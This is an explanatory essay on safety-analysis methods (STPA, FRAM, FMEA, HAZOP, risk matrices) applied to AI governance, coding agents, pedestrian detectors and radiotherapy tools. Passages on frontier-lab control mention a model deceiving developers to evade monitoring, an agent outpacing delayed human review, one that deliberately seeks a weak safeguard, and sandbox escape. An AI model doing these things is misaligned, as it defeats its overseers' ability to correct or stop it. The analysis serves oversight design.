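Much of this feedback may also come too late to prevent the harm. The law's whistleblower section, California's *Labor Code section 1107*, lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. For example, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The fourth kind, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

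Lawmakers have to wait longer still, because Cal OES's first annual report to them is not due until 1 January 2027 under the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The California Legislature allowed the office and the Attorney General to share individual reports at other times, but told them to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security first.

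The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models also deal with systemic risks. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues point out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) that neither the European nor the Californian rules define loss of control precisely enough for consistent oversight. Without a clear definition, a regulator lacks a goal, which is the first thing a controller needs.

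Dobbe recommends using the slower feedback from audits, accident investigations and reporting systems to revise the design and people's responsibilities. He warns that people may behave differently when they expect an audit, and that staff may not report problems if they fear the information will be used against them. An arrow marked "audit" or "staff reports" therefore needs its own analysis of how the information could fail to arrive.

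### A welfare tool in a Dutch city

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies written rules taken from the law and has no learned component. The city describes it in a public register of algorithms. The researchers drew a map mainly from this register and asked city staff, an ombudsman's researchers and campaigners from civil society organisations to correct it.

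City staff added the aldermen and the political bodies above them to the map. The aldermen rely on risk assessments to approve or reject such tools. The campaigners added ways to complain, including through the data protection authority and the courts. They doubted that welfare applicants would use the Dutch freedom of information law, which suits journalists and researchers better. The ombudsman's researchers added least because they found the method far from their own work. One of them remarked that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

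De Troya and colleagues then carried out an STPA. In one scenario, out-of-date records lead Avola to recommend refusing an eligible applicant, and the caseworker trusts the tool and agrees. The applicant complains, but the complaint goes back to the same caseworker. Nobody looks for patterns across complaints, so nobody asks the contractor to correct the software.

The scenario is hypothetical, and none of the eight participants took part as a welfare applicant. The researchers also found no evidence of rights violations in the city's own assessment. But in that assessment, the city answered a question about how it measures errors by describing them as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The city can't know that errors are marginal if it doesn't count them, and this gap in feedback exists whether or not the scenario has ever happened.

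### Controls with no named owner

Carlucci and colleagues had much less access to the organisation they studied. They modelled a generic frontier company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code, and reconstructed its safeguards from company policies, risk reports, research and laws. They defined loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They rejected FMEA, HAZOP and bowties because people can lose control gradually, without any part breaking or any single event triggering the loss.

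Their first method was Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Fleming presented in a 2015 thesis at MIT. It starts from a concept of operations, an early document that describes how people will run a system. The analyst turns the document into control loops, marks any missing parts, and checks whether the safety responsibilities are adequate and whether the controllers coordinate with one another.

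AI companies don't publish such a document, so the researchers wrote one from their sources. Where the sources didn't explain who governed something, the researchers recorded a gap instead of guessing. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies across 21 control relationships. The public record was fairly detailed about monitoring and code review but had much less detail about who sets the policies behind them.

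Four control actions had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the agent can access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it for the state
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting incidents to the regulator

California requires the summaries and the incident reports, so outsiders could reasonably expect to learn who is responsible for them.

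The researchers found a similar problem with automatic safeguards. For example, companies describe software that restricts an agent to a list of approved commands, but the public documents don't identify who decides what goes on the list. Code reviewers check one change at a time, so they can approve many small exceptions without noticing that the list no longer restricts much.

They also say that a named safety officer can expand deployment by allowing temporary internal use before a full audit, while nobody has matching authority to reduce it. This is slightly overstated, because their list of control relationships includes the safety officer's decisions to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The clearer gap is that nobody is named as able to withdraw a model already in use.

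The researchers acknowledge that a company may have assigned all these jobs without publishing the names. Their results show what outsiders can't verify, which matters to a regulator, but they don't show that any company lacks an owner for its controls.

### Stop commands that come too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues used three controllers: the safety team, a software engineer and the agent. One of their unsafe control actions is that the safety team stops the agent only after it has done something harmful.

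Published descriptions suggest that human review could come too late to stop an agent's actions. The reported delay between the end of an interaction and human review is about 30 minutes, and some agents work for hours or a whole day. An agent that runs one command every ten seconds would run 2,160 commands in a six-hour task before the 30-minute delay began. Automatic safeguards may block some of these commands, but human review would start only after the task had finished.

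Faster alerts would solve only part of the problem. The safety team may recognise the danger and then wait for approval, or each of two teams may assume that the other is dealing with it. Someone who knows the agent should be stopped may also hesitate because they expect to be blamed for the lost work. Stopping an agent that is working normally is unsafe too, because after a false alarm people may be less willing to give or obey the next order to stop. One resulting constraint is that the system must slow the agent down or hold back its output if it works faster than people can oversee it.

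Mylius suggests that companies include their existing emergency procedures as control actions in an STPA, then use the unsafe control actions it identifies to decide where they need new procedures, but leaves open whether this would be worthwhile.

### Safeguards that drift together

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), traces how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to create danger even when every control works as designed. Hollnagel described it in a 2012 book. An analyst describes each activity by up to six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. The analyst links two activities when the output of one becomes, for example, an input or control of the other, then asks what would happen if several activities were at the poor end of their acceptable range at once.

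In the generic company, one policy function sets the rules for the engineers, the agent, code review and monitoring. Over several months, staff might grant more exceptions, remove alerts that never find a problem and leave review rules unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but staff make them all under the same pressure to work faster. Several safeguards therefore weaken together, which is the drift that Rasmussen described.

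Suppose that code review and monitoring each miss 10% of dangerous changes. If their misses are independent, 1% of dangerous changes get past both. If each safeguard later misses 30%, then 9% get past both, or 30% if they also miss the same changes. A company that tested each safeguard only once, at the start, would still be using the 1% estimate.

When the company installs a new model, the agent's behaviour can change suddenly while the monitoring is still calibrated to the old model. Code review can also be less independent than it looks, because reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code and may only confirm that the two match.

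FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work. Carlucci and colleagues had only documents describing how work is supposed to happen, so they can't tell whether this drift has occurred anywhere. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately evaded monitoring would break this assumption, and it could look for a weak safeguard instead of waiting for several to weaken by chance.

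The researchers propose that companies disclose measurements as well as policies, such as the time from alert to intervention, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions. The public would see summary figures, and an auditor would get the full data in confidence. These measurements would show when practice drifts, even if the written safety policy stays the same.

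The study is also limited because all six losses it considers are the company's, including lost revenue, damage to its reputation and loss of control over its code. It leaves out deaths outside the company because the researchers treat them as losses to society at a higher level. That boundary is consistent, but a regulator would have to redo the analysis starting from the public's losses.

### Whether AI policy focuses too much on models

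Dobbe thinks policymakers neglect organisations because they treat safety as a property of models. His 2025 policy brief responds to the first International AI Safety Report, which defined a system as AI models plus components such as interfaces and filters, and left out the people. He argues that policymakers who accept this definition may overlook working procedures, training requirements and bans on certain uses.

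Flying can be safe even when weather forecasts are wrong, because crews train for sudden changes. Accurate face recognition can do great harm if its owner wants to persecute a group. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that good test results are necessary but don't establish safety.

Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron because safety requirements depend on the context of use, and a general-purpose model has too many contexts. He suggests simpler models for many safety-critical jobs. In their framework, Barrett and colleagues take more capable systems as given and ask how to control them, but don't address whether anyone should build or deploy them.

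A control diagram can't show what a model can do. One of the hazards in the study by Carlucci and colleagues is that the safeguards don't match the model's capabilities, and checking for this requires testing the model. If a new model can escape a sandbox that held the previous one, the diagram still looks the same after the upgrade. A test can reveal a danger that exists in many settings, although passing the test doesn't prove that the model is safe in any of them. Carlucci and colleagues therefore recommend using their methods alongside model evaluations.

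Dobbe's complaint about the balance of attention is still persuasive. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers and researchers have made only limited use of system safety and hazard analysis for frontier AI. But Dobbe's claim that nobody can say anything about safety without a context is too strong, since evidence of a dangerous ability is useful before anyone has chosen a use for the model. His description of policy is also partly out of date, because California's rules on whistleblowers and internal use apply to how companies behave.

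A harder objection is that regulators may not be controllers in any useful sense. Cal OES has no permit to withhold and relies heavily on companies' own reports. Even a stronger regulator can have a wrong process model. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX. The MAX version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

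Companies can also influence the commands they receive. Dobbe cites a finding that the technology industry is heavily overrepresented in the European bodies that write AI standards. The comparison between regulation and engineering control is weakest here, because an aircraft can't try to change how its autopilot controls it.

A STAMP diagram exposes these weaknesses only if the analyst draws the powers that exist. A box marked "regulator" above the company, with an arrow marked "oversight", would reassure readers without showing them what the regulator can do. In California, the arrow from Cal OES to the company should be marked "report incidents and risk summaries", and there should be no arrow marked "stop" because Cal OES doesn't have that power.

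## FMEA for learned components, and the trouble with risk scores

STPA doesn't list the ways a camera or a neural network can fail, so teams usually use FMEA for that. Listing failures this way works fairly well for a neural network, but the scores teams use to decide which failures to fix first have serious flaws even for ordinary machinery.

### The procedure

Rismani and colleagues divide the method into seven steps:

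1. List what each part has to do.
2. For each function, list the ways it could go wrong. These are the failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure mode and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the causes and score how often they occur from 1 to 10.
5. Identify the controls that would catch the failure and score how hard it is to detect from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000.
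7. Choose corrective actions, starting with the highest numbers.

On the usual detection scale, 10 means that nothing would catch the failure. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale in reverse, which would give the highest scores to the failures that are easiest to detect. A team should write down what each end of the scale means before scoring.

*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example row for a car's electric window. A small part in the motor bends (the cause), so the motor sometimes connects the wrong coils (the failure mode) and turns too slowly (the effect). *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) notes that one event can be a cause, a failure mode or an effect, depending on where the analyst looks in the chain. For the pedestrian-braking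 car, "the network misses a person" is an effect of poor training data, a failure mode of the network and a cause of the car not braking.

Engineers usually do a design FMEA for the product and a process FMEA for how they make it. A neural network needs both, because its behaviour comes from the training process.

### Rows for the pedestrian detector

The severity scores in this table are illustrative.

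| Failure mode | Example | Effect on the car | Severity | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed person | No mark on a man bending down | It doesn't brake | 10 | A radar that reports an object where the network marks nothing |
| False detection | A mark on a shadow | It brakes hard and a lorry hits it from behind | 9 | A rule that rejects marks too tall to be a person |
| Late detection | At 50 km/h, the first mark comes at 17 m instead of 22 m | It hits the person at about 33 km/h | 10 | Tests that record the distance at the first mark |
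| Wrong position | The mark puts a woman in the next lane | It doesn't brake | 10 | Tests that compare marks with measured positions |
| Misplaced confidence | A child gets a score of 0.3, and the program ignores marks below 0.5 | It doesn't brake | 10 | Tests that compare scores with how often the network is right |

The team could easily overlook late detection if it relied on an ordinary accuracy figure, because the network marks the person correctly in most of the images. Misplaced confidence has the same effect as a missed person but may be easier to fix. The team might only need to lower the cut-off, which would cause more false alarms, whereas a network that never detected the person needs retraining.

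Separate rows also help when some errors are much worse than others. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) uses FMEA to rank particular mistakes in reading traffic signs, such as taking a 60 km/h limit for 120. An accuracy figure would give that error the same weight as taking 120 for 60.

Nearly every severity in the table is a 10, because the detector's job is to stop the car from hitting people. The order of the rows therefore depends mostly on occurrence and detection.

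The process FMEA covers the steps that produce the network and put it in the car:

| Step | Failure mode | Effect on the network | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The team films only in summer | It misses people in low winter sun | Compare the pictures with the places and seasons in which people will drive |
| Labelling | Labellers skip people half hidden by parked cars | It learns to ignore them | Have a second team label a sample under a written rule |
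| Training | The team keeps the version with the best average accuracy, which is worse at recognising children | It misses more children | Compare versions separately for each group |
| Deployment | The car's processor handles five images a second instead of ten | Three marks take 0.4 s instead of 0.2 s, so the car brakes late | Time the network on the car's own processor |

The labelling failure is the hardest to detect. The same labellers often prepare the test pictures, so when the network ignores a half-hidden person, the test counts that as correct. A team that trusted its good test results would give this row a low detection score, when the score should be close to 10.

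### Whether learned components fail in new ways

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined how well the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, which requires analyses such as FMEA, suits machine learning. They accept that learning brings new kinds of fault, in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set. But they argue that such faults can only raise the component's error rate, so the failure is always an incorrect output for some input, as it is for most failures of ordinary software. They conclude that analysing the failures of a learned component is no different from analysing those of ordinary software, and that the standard's existing recommendations apply.

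The premise holds for the detector, because all five of its failure modes are wrong outputs if "input" includes a sequence of images and "output" includes the confidence score. The five rows come from the information the brake program needs, so a pedestrian detector written by hand, without machine learning, would need the same ones.

FMEA gives a weaker conclusion for a learned component. "Wrong output" is too vague a failure mode, as "valve doesn't work" would be. Analysts distinguish "stuck open" from "stuck closed" because the effects differ, and they have to divide up a network's errors for the same reason. The causes are also harder to establish, because there is no faulty line of code to find. "The training data lacked people bending down" is only a hypothesis until someone adds such pictures, retrains the network and tests it again.

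A hospital or carmaker that buys a finished network knows even less about why the network fails. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) applies FMEA to a hospital imaging process and reduces the causes of a wrong prediction to hardware failure, an unstable model and improper input. These three causes are enough to choose routine checks, but not to predict which patients the model will be wrong about.

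FMEA can therefore identify the errors that would do harm, the development steps that might produce them and the checks that might catch them, but it helps little in finding the inputs that trigger an error. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) describes a similar difficulty for a driverless vehicle, where the team needs a complete or at least representative set of scenes to trace each failure's effects.

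Some harms don't fit in an FMEA table. Salay and colleagues give the example of a driver who stops monitoring the steering because the automation seems more capable than it is, so harm can follow without any malfunction. A network could also miss 1% of adults on foot and 3% of wheelchair users, a difference that no single output would reveal. Such differences matter especially when teams apply FMEA to social harms.

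### Why occurrence is hard to score

Suppose the team's network misses 20 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test, or 0.2%, and 15 of those 20 were among the 100 people filmed in low sun. The miss rate is then 15% in low sun and about 0.05% elsewhere, so the average of 0.2% describes neither condition. On the scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, a score of 1 means a rate below 0.01% and a score of 10 means a rate above 5%. The low-sun failure gets a 10, and the rest get a low score.

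The average also depends on where people drive. Low sun accounted for one test encounter in a hundred. If it accounts for one in ten on a northern winter commute, the same network misses about 1.5% of pedestrians, nearly eight times the rate in the test.

Splitting the row by lighting solves this problem only if someone has noticed that lighting matters. Salay and colleagues warn that dangerous cases are often rare, so even a representative training set may contain few of them. Test sets can have the same gap. Salay and colleagues also note that an error rate is a long-run average, so a car may do better or worse over any particular stretch of driving. Younus and colleagues argue more broadly that FMEA becomes speculative for new technology, which has no history of failures to learn from.

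*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) suggests a better target than an average over images. The function must correctly detect each pedestrian within the critical range in any sequence of N images, and locate them accurately enough to avoid a collision. Ten successive misses of one person would violate this criterion, while ten isolated misses of different people might not. The criterion addresses errors that cluster in time, but errors that cluster in a group of people, such as wheelchair users, still need to be counted separately.

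### FMEAs of a radiotherapy planning tool

Radiotherapy provides some of the best-documented FMEAs of an automated clinical tool. The Radiation Planning Assistant, developed at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, produces a treatment plan from a patient's CT scan and a doctor's order. Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, analysed its use for cervical cancer. Nealon, Balter and colleagues (2021), in *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA*, later included contouring in their analysis, the step in which the software outlines organs and other structures on the scan.

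| | Kisling and colleagues | Nealon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Three medical physicists and a radiation oncologist | Staff from physics, radiation therapy, dose planning, medicine, software development and quality improvement |
| Failure modes | 68, with 113 causes | 290, of which 126 were specific to the tool |
| Highest score, before and after changes | 504, then 315 | 486, then 288 |
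| Mean score, before and after changes | 91, then 68 | 56.3, then 33.7 |

The version Kisling and colleagues studied found the pelvic bones by matching each scan to labelled example scans, without a neural network, so their study is better evidence about automation in a clinic than about learned components.

Their top-scoring failure concerned the isocentre, the point in the body where the beams are aimed. The software finds it from markers on the patient's skin, but wires or other objects can look like markers. The team scored this failure 7 for occurrence, 9 for severity and 8 for detection, for a product of 504. A second algorithm and a guided manual check reduced the detection score to 5 and the product to 315.

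The fall from 504 to 315 is a forecast, not a measurement, and the people who made it had helped to design the checks. They judged whether each check would be very, moderately or somewhat effective, and assumed that it would accordingly miss 20%, 50% or 80% of the failures that had previously gone undetected.

Some occurrence scores had a better basis, because the team had tested the software on about 500 scans. A failure that appeared twice got a 6, meaning a rate below 0.5%. But most of the failures on the list never appeared, so the team estimated their rates from experience. A failure that affects one scan in 250 has about a 13% chance of not appearing in 500 scans (0.996^500), so 500 scans without a failure don't rule out an occurrence score of either 1 or 6. If the failure has a severity of 9 and a detection score of 8, its risk score would be 72 with an occurrence score of 1 and 432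 with a 6. Kisling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are subjective and planned to update them as testing continued.

Nealon and colleagues discussed and scored every failure mode in twenty 90-minute meetings, about six minutes for each. They made changes to address the 21 that scored above 125, including a simpler interface and better training, and then scored those 21 again. They took the lower scores as a sign that FMEA reduces risk, which may be true, but the scores show only that the team expected its changes to work.

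Automation bias, operator error and software error caused their ten highest-scoring failures. According to *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, the largest group of the 290 failures concerned editing, reviewing and uploading contours. Other hospitals have had similar results. In *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow*, De Kerf, Barragan-Montero and colleagues (2025) had eight European centres score the risks of a hypothetical process that ended with a manual review. The centres rated the manual review and the automatic contouring as the riskiest steps, and considered the risk from the technical parts low.

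These results fit the experiments on wrong advice, but the method may also understate the technical risk. If a team expects a physician to review every plan, it can give a software error a lower detection score and list "The physician does not review the plan properly" in a separate row. Because FMEA analyzes one failure at a time, no row covers the dangerous case where both happen together.

The list of 290 was also incomplete. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) found 79 failure modes that neither earlier study had listed. The highest-scoring, at 360, was staff skipping a quality check because they assume the software has done it. Another was biased output for specific ethnic groups, which the experts scored 5 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 3 for detection. The product is 105, below the earlier study's threshold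 of 125. A clinic that mostly treats patients from an affected group might need a higher occurrence score and reach a different decision about the same software.

### What happens when ranks are multiplied

Suppose the network in the pedestrian-braking car rarely misses a person, and testing would probably reveal the failure. The team scores it 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection. A faulty setting also makes the brakes squeal, which the team scores 4, 5 and 4. The risk priority numbers are 40 for the missed person and 80 for the squeal, so the team would fix the squeal first.

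The radiotherapy scores include a real example of this. Before the extra checks, Kisling and colleagues gave a risk score of 240 to a badly placed dose calculation point, which had a severity of 4, and a lower score of 216 to an isocentre wrongly identified because of markers outside the scan, which had a severity of 9.

A fixed threshold can make such reversals more harmful. With the extra checks in place, corrupted plan documents had a severity of 10 and a risk priority number of 120, while poor positioning of the patient had a severity of 4 and a risk priority number of 168. Under the threshold that Nealon and colleagues later used, only the poor positioning would have required action.

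Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, explains why these scores should not be multiplied. The scores only rank failures, so the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. Multiplication makes sense only for quantities with equal steps and a true zero, such as weight. On the occurrence scale in Mercolli and colleagues' example, a failure that scores 10 is more than 500 times as frequent as one that scores 1, yet its score makes the product only ten times as large. Severity has no unit, so nobody can measure whether a death is two and a half times as bad as squealing brakes.

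Multiplying the scores also loses information. Three scores from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways, but Wheeler points out that they give only 120 different products, and up to 24 combinations share the same one. The products are also unevenly spaced, with none between 900 and 1,000. A product of 360 is higher than those of 862 of the 1,000 combinations, although it looks modest. Wheeler found that 360 could describe a dangerous failure that occurs without warning in one vehicle in three and that engineers have a moderately high chance of catching during design. It could also describe an equally common flaw in fit and finish that they can't catch during design.

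He proposes writing the three scores side by side, severity first, and sorting failures by the resulting code. A reader of his article objected that 811 would then rank above 799, although the 799 failure is nearly as severe, far more common and much harder to detect. The objection is fair and applies to any strict ordering by severity. *Risk analysis of the Unity 1.5T MR‐Linac adapt‐to‐shape workflow* takes a more cautious approach to another radiotherapy system. Its 14-person team ranked failures both by risk priority number and by severity alone, so a severe failure with a low number could still get attention.

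Comparing scores between hospitals is even less reliable. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that studies used different scales and definitions, and that some teams scored by consensus while others surveyed their members. It warns against using the collected scores for any analysis. The score of 504 from one radiotherapy study therefore can't be compared with a 240 from another.

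### Action priority in the car industry

In 2019, the American and German car industry associations AIAG and VDA published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the risk priority number with an action priority. The team still gives the same three scores but looks up their combination in a table to get a priority of high, medium or low. Severity affects the priority most and detection least. If the priority is high, the team must act or write down why the current controls are enough.

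| Severity, occurrence, detection | Risk priority number | Action priority |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 2 | 120 | High |
| 2, 6, 10 | 120 | Low |
| 10, 4, 2 | 80 | High |
| 7, 4, 4 | 112 | Medium |

The first two rows are Barsalou's examples, and the others come from HBK's *Examining Risk Priority Numbers in FMEA*. The table ranks HBK's pair in the opposite order from multiplication.

The 2021 edition of SAE J1739, another car-industry standard, still allows the risk priority number as an alternative to action priority. Barsalou also tested whether switching to action priority would save work, by simulating 10,000 combinations of scores and comparing it with a rule that required action at a risk priority number of 100 or more. The number of actions fell if a company acted only on high priorities, but did not change if it acted on medium priorities as well. The main benefit of action priority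 is therefore a better choice of what to fix.

Action priority doesn't solve the problem of scoring a neural network, because it still requires an occurrence score. A failure with a severity of 8 and an occurrence of 1 gets a low priority however hard it is to detect. A team that gives its network an occurrence score of 1 after a failure-free test in good weather would not be required to investigate further.

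### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of severity on the other. OpenAI's team used one to give a Codex hazard its 2B rating, and clinical safety teams use them too. In some versions, the rating is the product of the two band numbers, which causes the same kind of trouble as the risk priority number.

Consider a grid with five probability bands, each 0.2 wide, and five loss bands, each 20 units wide:

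| | Probability | Loss | Bands | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.39 | 39 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 15.2 |
| Risk B | 0.21 | 41 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 8.6 |

Risk B gets the higher score, although its expected loss is little more than half that of A. This happens because the grid doesn't show where a risk falls within a band, and A is at the top of both its bands while B is just above the bottom of its own.

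Tony Cox's 2008 article *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* analyses such errors. According to a summary by the risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018), Cox found that a matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher. When frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, the ratings can be worse than random.

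This can happen with a coarse grid that divides probability at 0.5 and loss at 50, and rates a risk low if both values are below those lines and medium if one is above. A risk with probability 0.4 and loss 35 is low, with an expected loss of 14. A risk with probability 0.6 and loss 15 and one with probability 0.15 and loss 60 are both medium, but each has an expected loss of only 9. Using the ratings to pick the larger risk would be wrong every time the first is compared with either of the others, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that this pattern is common in practice, because many situations mix frequent small problems with rare large ones. The pedestrian-braking car is an example, with many needless jolts and very few collisions.

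Talbot still defends matrices. He says they can be very effective for getting timely results in a facilitated workshop and for presenting data, though they can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. Another possible defence is that Cox's examples assume exact probabilities, which teams seldom have. If nobody can tell 0.21 from 0.39, no method will rank the two risks reliably. That is a reason to record a tie, but the matrix would still give one a 4 and the other a 6.

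The defence is a better argument for the discussion than for the rating. Two engineers who disagree about whether "the network misses a person in low sun" is rare or occasional may discover that nobody has counted the low-sun pictures in the test set. Wheeler never uses FMEA himself, but he similarly thinks that doing one before production can reveal something the team has overlooked, which is better than doing nothing. For the car, the team could count those pictures and test more of them before deciding whether to spend its money on a radar or on new training data.

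## HAZOP guidewords and triggering conditions for learned functions

An FMEA of the pedestrian detector lists errors such as a missed person, but it doesn't show much about which scenes would cause them. HAZOP guidewords prompt a team to think of such scenes. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard, adds a procedure for testing them and for redesigning the function when it can't handle them.

### How a HAZOP meeting runs

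A leader takes a small team of designers and operators through the design, one element at a time:

1. The team states what the element should do.
2. The leader combines one of its properties with a guideword to suggest a deviation.
3. The team asks whether the deviation could happen, and why.
4. It works out the consequences.
5. It lists the existing safeguards, records any action still needed and moves to the next guideword.

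*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) adapts a list of guidewords from the international HAZOP standard: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than, early, late, before and after. "Early" and "late" refer to clock time, while "before" and "after" refer to the order of events.

For the car, one element is the set of marks that the network sends to the brake program. The network should send one mark around each person in view, ten times a second. The guidewords "no" and "late" suggest failure modes that the FMEA already covers, but others suggest less obvious problems.

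| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of | The mark covers only a man's upper half | He is pushing a loaded trolley | He seems twice as far away, so the car brakes late | None |
| As well as | The mark takes in a woman and the signpost behind her | The two overlap in the image | She seems closer than she is, so the car brakes early | None |
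| After | Marks from an old image arrive after those from a newer one | The processor handles several images at once | The program puts a child back on the pavement | Time stamps, if the program checks them |
| Reverse | The image is upside down | A mechanic fitted the new camera the wrong way up | The network recognises almost nobody | A check at start-up |

The first row matters because the program estimates distance from a person's height in the image. At 50 km/h the car needs 19 m to stop. If the program estimates the man's distance at twice its true value, the car brakes when he is 9.5 m away and hits him at about 44 km/h. The network has found him, so a test that counts only missed people could leave this error undetected.

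Guiochet used the method on a robot that helps frail patients to stand and walk. One condition for starting was that the battery had enough charge. Applying the guideword "no" to this condition gave a scenario in which the robot begins to lift a patient on a low battery, stops halfway and lets the patient fall. The remedy was to calculate the worst-case power consumption in advance. An earlier workshop had found six of the project's 16 hazards, while the HAZOP found all 16. The HAZOP also took more work, so the guidewords may not explain the whole improvement.

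### Guidewords for a data pipeline

HAZOP works on procedures as well as equipment, so a team can apply it to the steps that produce a network. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) did this for an underwater robot that uses a camera to find its dock. They analysed the whole robot, then the development of its network, then the network's internal layers.

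They added five guidewords for the last two levels. "Wrong" covers incorrect settings and values, "invalid" covers data that may conflict with other components, and "incomplete" covers data with missing values. "Perturbed" means that an outside attacker has altered the data, and "incapable" means that nobody can label part of it. Three of these give useful rows for the pedestrian detector:

| Step | Guideword | Deviation | Effect | Possible check |
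|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Incapable | Nobody can tell whether a grey shape at dusk is a person or a post | Labellers skip it, so the network never learns from the hardest pictures | Let labellers answer "can't tell", and count those answers for each kind of lighting |
| Preprocessing | Invalid | One batch stores brightness from 0 to 255 and the rest from 0 to 1 | The network learns badly from that batch | Check the range of values in every batch |
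| Deployment | Perturbed | Someone wears a pattern designed to fool the network | The network doesn't mark the wearer | Test with such patterns, and add a radar |

The published rows for the robot are more general. For labelling, the guideword "incapable" leads to "low prediction accuracy", and the remedy is a sanity check on the labels. For preprocessing, Qi and colleagues used the ordinary guideword "part of" for staff who clean only some of the data. For deployment, they wrote "attacked" instead of "perturbed" and proposed defensive distillation, a training technique, against inputs that an attacker has subtly altered. Carlini and Wagner had already shown in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017) that attackers could defeat this technique, so a team shouldn't copy that remedy.

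"Low prediction accuracy" is also too vague to act on, because the team needs to know which objects the robot will fail to recognise and when. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing guidewords is subjective and that two experts may use different words for the same cause.

Their analysis of the network's layers is the least convincing part. A deviation is a departure from what someone intended. Labellers can deviate from their written instructions, but no engineer has specified what the fortieth layer of a network should do with a picture of a trolley. The rows for this level mostly contain general advice on training, such as using more layers or a lower learning rate.

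### Checking test images for known difficulties

*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel et al., 2015) applies guidewords to the scene as well as the camera. Its elements include light sources, the air, objects and the observer (the camera and its electronics). For the car, "more" light suggests low sun, "part of" an object suggests a man partly hidden by a trolley, and "less" focus suggests a raindrop on the lens.

The result was a public checklist of more than 900 hazards for computer vision. The researchers then looked for those hazards in Middlebury and KITTI, two popular collections of test images for stereo vision, which estimates distance from a pair of cameras. Six stereo programs performed worse where the hazards appeared than they did on average. This is good evidence that the checklist identifies real difficulties, although the experiment did not cover pedestrian detection.

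A team can use such a list to find gaps in even a large test set. For example, ten thousand pictures of pedestrians taken at noon include none with a low sun. The team still has to count the pictures for each condition, because a tick against "low sun" may represent only one.

### Why the combinations multiply

Suppose the car's design has five elements with four properties each. Applying eleven guidewords to each property gives 220 deviations, which take the team 11 hours to review at three minutes each. Reviewing every pair of deviations as well, such as low sun with a half-hidden person, would add 24,090 pairs and about 1,200 hours.

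Guiochet warns that a HAZOP can grow unmanageably large in this way if analysts consider too many deviations or too much detail, but reports that this didn't happen in three robot projects. In each project, one analyst considered about 1,000 to 2,500 deviations in less than half a month of work, and experts then checked the results. The analyses produced lists of 16 to 28 hazards.

The analysts' judgement still made a large difference. In two of the projects, which concerned factory robots of similar complexity, one analyst considered 45% of the deviations meaningful and the other only 6%, yet the second listed more hazards, 28 against 21. The second analyst may have skipped repeats, but the number of rows in a HAZOP is evidently a poor measure of its quality.

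To limit the work, Guiochet analysed one deviation at a time and left the surroundings out of the tables. He admits that the same task might produce different deviations in bright or dim light. Leaving out the surroundings is a serious omission for a camera, because lighting often turns a small weakness into an accident.

### Harm without malfunction

HAZOP users look for departures from the design intention, but a car can also hurt someone while every part works as intended. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. In 2022, ISO published a companion standard, ISO 21448, for hazards in the intended function. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks.

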